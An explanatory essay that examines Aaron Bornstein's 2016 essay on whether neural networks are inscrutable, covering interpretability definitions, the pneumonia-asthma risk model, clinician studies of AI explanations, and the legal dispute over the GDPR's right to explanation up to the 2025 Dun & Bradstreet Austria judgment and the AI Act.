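# Aaron Bornstein on the Demand to Explain Algorithmic Decisions, and the Right to Explanation

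## What Bornstein's essay says about the demand for explanation

Lenders, hospitals and courts use computer programs that learn from past records to estimate who will repay a loan, which patients face complications and which defendants may offend again. The people who act on these estimates often want reasons for them, as do the people whose loans, treatment or liberty depend on them. But nobody can easily explain the estimates that many of the most accurate programs produce. Computer scientists call the effort to supply reasons interpretability or explainability. Lawyers in Europe argue over a "right to explanation", meaning a person's claim to know how an automated decision about them was made.

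Aaron Bornstein, then a researcher at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, touched on the demand to explain algorithmic decisions and the right to explanation in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), an essay published on 29 August in issue 40 of the science magazine Nautilus. As a neuroscientist, he studied how people use memory to plan. He had a mathematics degree from MIT and a doctorate from New York University, according to UCI's *New faculty feature* (2019), and he is now an associate professor of cognitive sciences at the University of California, Irvine. His main question is whether people can come to understand neural networks, or must choose between a program that predicts well and a program they can follow. Most of the essay describes researchers who are trying to find out how the networks work, and he discusses who wants explanations, and why, only briefly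 in several places.

Bornstein's 2016 essay reports scientists' views without recommending any law or policy, and it does not use the word "accountability". He was more critical a year later in *Are Algorithms Building the New Infrastructure of Racism?* (2017), where he described some algorithmic decisions as depending on race and gender in ways "as inscrutable as they are unethical".

### Three terms

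A neural network is a program that learns patterns from data by adjusting many numerical connections. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers, and each one turns many numbers into one number and passes it on. During training, a computer feeds in examples with known answers and adjusts the connections until the network's output matches those answers as closely as possible. The result is a long list of numbers, called weights, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself. AlexNet, the photo-labelling network that Bornstein uses as his example, has more than 60 million weights. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told him that to claim some understanding of it, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers." Anyone who has the file can read every weight, so the difficulty is not secrecy.

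An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read and follow, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree (a chart of questions that leads to an answer). A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, because nobody can read the model itself. Yosinski's software, for example, highlights the parts of a picture that most stimulate a chosen neuron. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes another technique, which is to report the earlier cases that the model treats as most similar to the present one, so that a tumour is explained as malignant because it resembles those cases. An interpretable model shows the actual steps of the decision, but someone has to check that a post-hoc explanation matches them. This is partly why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin tells Bornstein that such explanations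 are problematic by nature.

### Who asks, and for what

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, wrote in a 2015 blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, that "demands of interpretability emerge from outside the core machine learning community". In his experience, they come from people who have to use the models. Bornstein's Nautilus essay includes four parties with distinct requests, though he doesn't list them together. Three of them fit Lipton's description.

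In one of Bornstein's examples, the demand comes from a corporate client. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, built a neural network for an insurance company and also offered it a less accurate rule-based model. The company chose the rule-based model. "They could relate to [it] more," Malioutov says, adding that the client valued intuition highly. In this account, the client wanted a model that made sense to its own staff, and nobody asks how any particular customer is treated.

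Clinicians want to catch a dangerous error before it reaches a patient. In the pneumonia study that Bornstein retells, readable rules were useful because they alarmed the doctors rather than comforting them. The rules exposed bad advice about patients with asthma, which neural networks trained on the same records had almost certainly absorbed too.

Bornstein briefly describes governments as wanting transparency on behalf of their citizens. He quotes computer scientists and a philosopher, but none of those citizens, such as patients, policyholders or borrowers.

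The engineers, who are the insiders, want to repair their systems and move them to new settings. Dhruv Batra, then at Virginia Tech, describes a network that answered questions about photographs about as accurately as the best humans. To decide whether a window had drapes, it looked first at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. Apparently, windows with drapes tended to be in bedrooms in the training photographs. Such a network can score very well and still be wrong about a bedroom with bare windows, and an engineer couldn't tell this from its score.

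Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives Bornstein the fullest version of the engineers' case. He describes two problems that could put hard limits on machines nobody can interpret. He calls one of them "composability". Playing Go or driving a car involves many decisions, and when the outcome is bad, a network cannot efficiently learn which decision caused it. Engineers ordinarily build from components they understand, so when a car brakes late they can test the sensor and the brake separately and replace the faulty one, but a single trained network has no such part to replace.

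The other problem is "domain adaptability", the ability to apply in one setting what one has learned in another. Arora's example is a program that learns language from formal text such as Wikipedia and then fails completely on Twitter. Bornstein introduces the problem with a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson, at Sussex University, had software design a circuit to tell two audio tones apart. After thousands of rounds of rearrangement, the circuit worked almost perfectly. It used fewer components than a human engineer would have, and some of them weren't wired to the rest. Thompson found that it exploited faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. It failed when he copied the layout onto another batch of components or when the temperature changed.

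Arora's language example is out of date. Today's language models handle both slang and encyclopedia prose, and their developers did not have to learn to interpret the networks first. The request behind the example is less dated. Engineers still want to know how a system will behave in conditions it has not encountered, and they want a way to adjust it.

An explanation that satisfies one of these parties can be useless to another. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses someone a loan. The applicant may need to know only that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision. That tells an engineer almost nothing about whether the network will still work in a recession. The engineer's map of which neurons respond to which inputs would be just as unhelpful to the applicant. A clinician's safety check concerns a rule that applies to a whole class of patients, so a model can pass it and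 still be wrong about an individual patient.

A paper from the workshop series Bornstein attended soon developed this point. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight kinds of transparency by audience and purpose, including helping a developer debug, letting a user understand and challenge a decision, giving an expert a trail to audit after an accident, and making users comfortable enough to keep using the system. Weller thinks making users comfortable mainly benefits whoever deploys the system. He illustrates the risk with a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they gave a real one ("I'm in a rush"), and 93% when they gave an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). Malioutov's client received a real set of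 rules rather than an empty phrase, but feeling able to relate to a model is weak evidence of having understood it.

Interests can also conflict. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) separates six roles around a machine learning system, including its creators, the people who make decisions with it and the people those decisions affect. In one example, a loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a lower risk score, while the lender worries that an applicant who knows this will game the system.

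Some recent definitions decide who an explanation is for with little discussion. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reserves "interpretable" for models that developers and domain experts can directly understand, which leaves out the refused borrower. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) likewise argues that practitioners and experts demand more, at least about the source of the information behind an explanation. That may be true of technical detail, but a technically richer explanation would not necessarily help the borrower more.

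### The paragraph on European law

Bornstein discusses the right to explanation in only one paragraph, which is four sentences long. He begins by saying that governments are starting to worry about "inscrutable neural-network oracles". He reports that lawmakers in Brussels have proposed a right to explanation, which would let citizens "demand transparency for algorithmic decisions". He says the legislation may be hard to implement because "the legislators didn't specify exactly what 'transparency' means". He cannot tell whether they left the word undefined because they were unaware of the difficulty or because they understood how hard it was.

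Bornstein does not name the law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or quote its text. His only citation is an article in *Wired*, although a closer source was available. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) had summarised the regulation's potential effect on machine learning in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, two months before his essay came out.

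The second of the four sentences introduces a right to *explanation* but then describes it as a demand for *transparency*. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the two, defining explainability as how well a system can clarify the cause of its outputs, and transparency as how much it discloses about its internal workings and training data. On those definitions, a citizen could receive all 60 million weights and still have no explanation, or receive a good explanation without seeing any weights. So if the legislators did leave "transparency" open, what citizens could demand would depend heavily on which of the two meanings a court chose.

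In the next paragraph of the essay, Bornstein goes further and writes that "some believe that such a definition might be impossible." He does not say who believes this, and the support he offers concerns how opaque networks are. We can know everything about what a network is doing, he writes, since it is only a computer program, but "we can discern very little about how or why". Transparency could still be clearly defined even if that is true. A legislature can replace a vague word with a precise one, but if nobody can work out why a network produced a given output, precise wording will only make the failure to comply easier to see.

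### The panel in New York

Near the end of the essay, Bornstein describes a workshop on human interpretability that Malioutov and two colleagues organised at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It met in New York on 23 June, according to the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016). At the end, some of the presenters sat on a panel and tried to define "interpretability". Bornstein counted as many answers as panelists. The group then seemed to agree that an interpretable model must at least be simple, but split again over what simple means. "Simplicity is not so simple," Malioutov says. It might mean using the fewest features (the separate facts a model takes in), drawing the sharpest distinctions, or being the smallest program. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, it could use only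 age and income but divide them with thousands of thresholds. The workshop ended without an answer.

A panel discussion is thin evidence taken alone, because academics on a stage will disagree about most things. Lipton's paper, which Bornstein cites and which was itself a contribution to the workshop, has more to it. It divides transparency into three properties:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Most people could do this for a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) with 20 parameters, and few would attempt it with a thousand.
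- *Decomposability*: every input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Even here Lipton urges caution, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also takes in old age, infancy and weak immunity.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

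Post-hoc interpretation is another notion, and it need not reveal how the model works. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, mathematicians understand well how a linear model with a vast number of inputs trains, but no human could simulate it, so Lipton ranks it no higher than a deep neural network in that respect. Lipton therefore concludes that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept".

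Bornstein presents Lipton mainly as a sceptic, quoting the suggestion that researchers could "place faith in empirical success" and stop trying to interpret. But Lipton ends the 2015 post by calling the desire for interpretability often sincere and often justified. The 2016 paper offers a modest remedy, which is that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first fix a specific definition. Lipton therefore supports the view that the word has several meanings, but the paper does not support the stronger claim that nobody can define it, since it gives several definitions. Bornstein's own image for the problem is closer to Lipton's view than to that of the unnamed "some". He borrows it from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in a 1998 talk, *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, described words such as "memory" and "learning" as suitcases packed with different ideas.

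Ten years after Bornstein's essay, researchers still have not agreed on what "interpretability" and "explanation" mean. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports no consensus on what counts as an explanation. In its survey, 34 responses named 40 distinct methods. This variety alone doesn't show disagreement over definitions, since different tasks call for different methods. But 16 of the methods belonged to one family, feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, and it also lacks an agreed formal definition.

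Put the European paragraph together with the closing scene and an argument emerges, one that Bornstein never sets out in full:

1. European law will let citizens demand transparency about algorithmic decisions.
2. The law does not say what transparency means.
3. The researchers best placed to supply a meaning cannot agree on one.
4. So the law may be hard to apply.

Bornstein states the first two steps and the conclusion outright. The third step comes from the workshop, and he makes the link to the law himself, since Lipton's paper, as first posted, does not discuss European legislation. The argument also depends on two unstated assumptions. One is that the transparency in the law is what the panelists were trying to define. The other is that judges and regulators cannot apply a word until scientists have settled what it means.

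## High-stakes decisions: the pneumonia model and the insurance client

The pneumonia study in Bornstein's essay took place twenty years before the panel in New York, which could not define an interpretable model. The study's doctors and computer scientists had no definition either, but they made good use of such a model. Bornstein took the example from a paper by Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who had worked on the study's neural networks in the 1990s.

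### What happened in the pneumonia study

The project's goal was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues reused its data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and included 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma.

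The original team tried several methods on these records, including neural networks, a program that wrote if-then rules, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability. Caruana and colleagues compare methods by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these records, and 0.86 to 0.77 on a second, smaller set.

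Then the rule-writing program produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the team wanted a model to pick out people to treat at home, and this rule picked out some of the people who most needed a hospital.

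The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and judged them too risky for patients. It knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but it worried about other patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, so a network might rate them as safe to send home.

No neural network from the study was later used to guide treatment. Caruana and colleagues write that the team used logistic regression instead, but they report no clinical trial of it or results for patients. The team's own two papers tested models only on past records.

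Bornstein gets the main point right, but he describes a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center predicting severe complications, and he attributes the asthma pattern to "hospital policy". The 14,199 patients in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, so no single hospital's policy can explain the pattern. His description is closer to the second set of records, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) analysed in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. Those 2,287 patients came from five institutions, two of them in Pittsburgh, and the models predicted severe complications and intensive-care admissions as well as deaths.

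The explanation for the pattern is also less certain than Bornstein makes it sound. In Caruana's 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors say the rule is "probably" a true pattern. They suggest intensive care as one reason, and another is that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. None of the 46 facts recorded treatment, so the team could not use them to check either reason.

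### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital has treated 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma. Under ordinary care, 200 of them would have had severe complications, but the hospital put them all in intensive care and only 50 did. That is a rate of 5%, compared with 10% among its other pneumonia patients, so a model trained on the hospital's records will rank the asthma patients as lower risk. If the hospital acts on that ranking and sends the next 1,000 asthma patients home, where care is no better than ordinary care, it should expect at least 200 of them to have severe complications instead of 50.

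The standard check would not detect this. Developers usually train a model on some of the records and test how well it predicts the rest. Suppose the test records include 300 of the asthma patients. The model predicts 15 cases among them, and the records show about 15, because these patients went to intensive care too. A model that gave their true risk under ordinary care would predict 60, so the test would rate it as less accurate than the dangerous model.

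The 2005 study has a similar problem. Its best neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and only five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this and say they assumed the outcomes would have been the same. On that basis they estimated that the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. The assumption may be reasonable for most low-risk patients, but it is wrong for anyone who was low-risk only because they were treated in hospital.

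### Faith in empirical success

There is a decent case for Lipton's suggestion that researchers could "place faith in empirical success", though it looks weak next to this example. He was writing about enormous datasets. As Bornstein reports the argument, one purpose of machine learning is to use more information than a person could consciously consider, and requiring that people be able to follow the model may sacrifice that advantage. Medicine also accepts some drugs because they work in trials, even when nobody fully understands how.

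A drug trial, though, tests what happens when doctors give the drug. The pneumonia networks had succeeded at predicting deaths under existing hospital care, and the plan was to change that care. Whether empirical success is good enough depends on whether someone has tested the effects of acting on the predictions or only their accuracy.

More records of the same kind would not have exposed the asthma problem. Testing at a new hospital would have revealed it only if that hospital treated asthma patients differently, and the pattern had already held in data from 78 hospitals. Outside testing can, however, show that a model is simply inaccurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations, they found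 that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes.

An easier test is to enter the same patient's record into the network twice, changing only whether the patient has asthma. If the predicted risk falls when asthma is added, the tester has found the pattern without examining the network's weights. But the tester has to think of checking asthma first and know that it should not lower the risk.

The most direct test is a trial of the decisions themselves. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical, since some very sick people would end up at home. They proposed instead to randomise which clinicians could see the model's advice, then compare how their patients did. Even so, a good average result could hide harm to a small group such as asthma patients unless someone looked at that group separately, and the trial would detect the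 harm only after it had happened. Lipton's advice is reasonable if "success" means a trial like this with close monitoring, but unsafe if it means a high score on held-back records.

Reading the model has limits too. The asthma rule helped because people doubted it. Caruana thinks people can question it without medical training, which may be true, but doctors had to explain why the pattern existed and why it made the model dangerous. Other patterns are harder to judge. When Caruana's team later built a readable model from the same records, it also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the rule-writing program had missed. The team suspected the same cause as with asthma but said this needed more investigation.

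The records also don't contain the right correction. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, and Caruana and colleagues note that an expert could simply change the asthma weight from negative to positive, or to zero. In the invented hospital, a weight of zero would give asthma patients roughly the same 10% risk as everyone else, but their real risk under ordinary care is 20%, a figure that has to come from someone's medical knowledge.

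### The insurance client

Dmitry Malioutov's insurance client turned down his neural network for a less accurate set of rules. Bornstein calls the client a mathematically sophisticated company "for which every percentage point of accuracy mattered", and offers its choice as evidence that people are reluctant to gamble on neural networks. But he gives no accuracy figure for either model and does not say what the company used them for, and Malioutov couldn't say much about the work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much accuracy the client gave up, or whether it gained anything beyond comfort. Unlike the pneumonia rules, the client's rules are not known to have exposed a mistake.

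An insurer may also need readable rules less than a hospital does. Caruana points out that the pneumonia model would work well for an insurance company setting prices and reserves. Asthma patients will keep getting fast, aggressive care and will therefore die less often, so a company that removed this pattern from the model would make its forecasts worse. The pattern is an error only when someone uses it to decide who gets that care. For forecasting alone, accuracy on held-back records is close to the right test, at least while medical practice stays the same. Malioutov's client therefore had a weaker safety reason to sacrifice accuracy than the pneumonia team did if it was only forecasting, but it could have faced the same problem as the hospital if it was deciding how to treat its customers.

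### The DARPA chart and the trade-off

Both stories seem to involve a trade-off between accuracy and understanding. Bornstein illustrates it with a chart that David Gunning, a programme manager at the American military research agency DARPA, showed at a conference in early 2016. The chart places deep neural networks as the most accurate and least understandable methods, and decision trees as the least accurate and most understandable. Bornstein cites no experiment behind the chart and no task on which anyone measured the methods, so it is best read as a summary of a common opinion. It also puts explainability on a single scale, which does not fit Lipton's list of separate properties.

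The measurements from the pneumonia studies fit the chart poorly. In 1997 the eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other. In 2005 the best neural network had an AUC of 0.863 and the readable rules had 0.851, which was not a statistically significant difference. These results only weakly support Bornstein's statement that the networks "were right more often." Logistic regression did significantly worse, at 0.774, and Caruana quotes this wide gap. But the same method had scored 0.828 when the team trained it on 1,200 patients instead of 1,601. More data should not normally make a model that much worse. Cooper and colleagues suspected that their way of choosing variables was the cause, so some of the gap may have come from how they built that one model.

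Caruana's readable model is stronger evidence. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which works like a scorecard. For each fact about a patient, a curve converts the value into risk points. Being under 50 takes off about a quarter of a point, for instance, and being over 85 adds about a third. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

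Here β₀ is a starting value, each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one fact, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a small two-way chart for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model has 46 single terms and ten pairs, and a doctor can inspect every one and redraw any that seem wrong. On the 14,199 patients, its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. Caruana says it matches the best neural networks from the 1990s.

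The result held on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 facts about each, the readable model scored 0.783, level with the best unreadable method the team tried. But it needed more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to work through by hand, so the team shows only the six that add most to a given patient's risk.

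These two cases show that the trade-off is not a general law, as Cynthia Rudin argued at length in a 2019 paper. But in both cases the data were tables of facts that already mean something to a doctor, such as age or blood pressure. We can infer little from them about photographs or free text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing on its own.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

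Many medical AI systems now explain their output in ordinary language, and researchers have begun to test whether these explanations help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group that saw only a diagnosis.

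The study's figures give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75%), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better advice. In the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% without it.

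Sources can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, but the difference is large.

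*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* summarises an experiment that is closer to the asthma problem, because the AI was systematically biased. Among 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, the biased AI lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even with explanations, which did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. The pneumonia team had an easier job in one respect, because it could see a rule about all asthma patients and ask the doctors about it in a project meeting. A clinician who sees an explanation for a single patient may find nothing odd in it, even if the model is making the same mistake about thousands of others.

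## The European right to explanation, from 2016 to the present

Bornstein wrote in August 2016 that the European Union had "recently proposed" a right to explanation, but the EU had already adopted the GDPR on 27 April, and it was due to apply from May 2018. The slip is small, but anyone could already check the final text, and none of its articles mentions a right to explanation.

### What the regulation contains

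Three parts of the GDPR matter here:

- *Article 22* is binding. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person bring in a human, give their own view and contest the decision. The list does not include an explanation.
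- *Articles 13 to 15* are binding too. When a decision falls under Article 22, the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to volunteer this when they obtain someone's data, and Article 15 lets the person ask for it.
- *Recital 71*, in the preamble, is not binding. It lists the same safeguards as Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

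Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create rights themselves. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) quote a 1989 European ruling that a recital may help clarify a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".

Bornstein is only partly right that the legislators never specified what "transparency" means. Recital 58 says that information must be concise, easy to find and easy to understand, and Article 12 makes most of this binding. These rules cover how a company must present its information. Bornstein doesn't mention the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the legislators left open what that information has to contain.

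### How the claim reached Bornstein

The *Wired* article that Bornstein cites is Cade Metz's "Artificial Intelligence Is Setting Up the Internet for a Huge Clash with Europe", published on 11 July 2016. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) lists it among the press coverage that followed two "explosive" papers from Oxford. Only one of the two, by Goodman and Flaxman, was out by that July. They contributed it to the New York workshop that Bornstein wrote about, though he seems to have taken the claim from *Wired*.

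Goodman and Flaxman later softened the claim. In their 2016 abstract, they wrote that the law "will also effectively create" a right to explanation. In the version they published in *AI Magazine* in October 2017, they wrote "may also effectively create" and limited the right to decisions that significantly affect the user. The workshop version relied on Recital 71, according to Selbst and Powles, while the later one dropped the recital and relied on Articles 13 and 14, presumably because a recital cannot impose a requirement. Bornstein had only the earlier version, and he presented its claim as settled law when it rested mainly on a sentence in a non-binding recital.

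### The dispute among lawyers

Wachter and colleagues wrote their paper to dispute this claim, and they cite Metz's article as an example of it. They distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. A lender can tell every applicant in advance what kinds of data it uses and how a credit score affects the interest rate. After it has scored an applicant, it can also tell her the score, which facts counted in her case and how heavily, and she would need this second kind of information to know why she was refused.

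Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The right that people have in mind is a right to an explanation of a particular decision, after the decision.
2. Recital 71 describes that right, but recitals do not bind.
3. Article 22 does bind, but the legislators deliberately left explanation out of it.
4. Articles 13 and 14 bind too, but they apply when a company obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain.
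5. Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, so it requires the same general information, even if the person asks after the decision.
6. People therefore have only a limited "right to be informed" about how the system works.

The evidence for the third step is good, because the legislators evidently knew the difference between an article and a recital. The European Parliament's draft put "an explanation of the decision reached" in the binding article. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted it in a recital, and the final text followed the Council.

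The fifth step is weaker because a person can use Article 15 at any time, including after a refusal, so timing doesn't rule out an explanation of the decision. Wachter and colleagues rely instead on the phrase "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future, and on the right of access in a 1995 directive, which member states had mostly read as covering general information. They concede that the wording alone doesn't settle the question, and that courts might later add a right to explanation to the safeguards in Article 22.

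Selbst and Powles agree that Recital 71 is not binding and that Article 22 alone does not establish the right. They think Articles 13 to 15 do, because the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that those articles require amounts to an explanation, whatever one calls it. They argue that the information has to be meaningful to the person concerned, who probably has no technical training. They would judge it by what it allows that person to do, such as understand the decision well enough to work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They oppose a fixed list of what an explanation must contain, because it might rule out neural networks that a company could usefully explain in some other way.

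Selbst and Powles also object to the title of the Wachter paper, which denies that a right to explanation exists, even though the paper calls the "right to be informed" a "limited right to explanation" of how a system works. They expected the first company sued under these provisions to cite the title in its defence.

Their most interesting objection is to the distinction between a system and its decisions. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the model, together with the applicant's data, already explains her result. This is convincing for a short scorecard, because anyone with the table of points can add up their own total. It is less convincing for a large neural network, where the complete account is millions of weights and anything readable is a summary. A bank might truthfully say that income matters most across all its customers,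 even though it refused this applicant over one missed payment. The distinction therefore still matters for summaries, which are what most people would receive.

The exchange did not settle the matter. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale called the provisions a "strange mishmash" and doubted that they firmly required an explanation in any circumstances.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

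The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was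 responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went back to court.

The company's information also did not seem to describe what had happened to CK, however clearly it was presented. According to that information, her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

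One difficulty was that Dun & Bradstreet had only produced a score, while the phone operator had refused the contract. The Court had already dealt with a similar situation in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

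On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and the result it produced. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and intelligibly. The Court's main reason was that people cannot properly use their Article 22 right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

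This is close to what Selbst and Powles argued in 2017, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that people are entitled only to a general description. Wachter and colleagues' point about recitals still holds, since the Court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15 and did not enforce it as a rule. But the recital mattered more than their argument suggested. The judgment does not discuss the earlier drafts, which were their best evidence.

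The Court also held that a company cannot satisfy Article 15 by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is short or clear enough. Nor may a company refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated. For a credit score, the Court suggested, it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, CK might learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

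A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The company may still be able to keep its formula from a customer, but the Court ruled out blanket exclusions such as Austria's, which had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

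### Whether the judgment answers Bornstein

According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". A judge can apply this test by asking whether CK now knows enough to dispute her score. The judge doesn't need the general definition of transparency that Bornstein found missing, or agreement among computer scientists on what makes a model simple.

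Bornstein was nevertheless right that implementation would be difficult. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling in Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. The Court of Justice does not decide such disputes itself, so it interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to work out what CK should receive.

The case also did little to test Bornstein's technical worry. The expert's list of factors, values and ranges suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used something like a scorecard, which a person can follow with some help. A lender using a large neural network would have to find out which "principles" the network had actually applied before it could explain them. If such networks are as opaque as Bornstein says, the lender may be unable to comply.

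Selbst and Powles had already accepted that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, companies cannot use that technology without breaking the law or changing it. Under the 2025 judgment, the opacity of neural networks is mainly a problem for the companies that choose to use them, whereas Bornstein treats it as a problem for the legislation.

### The AI Act and its dates

The GDPR's right has a large gap because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a lender's staff genuinely weigh a credit score against other evidence, the right may not apply.

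Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III to make a decision. The list covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, including credit. Someone significantly affected by such a decision, who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it supplements the GDPR.

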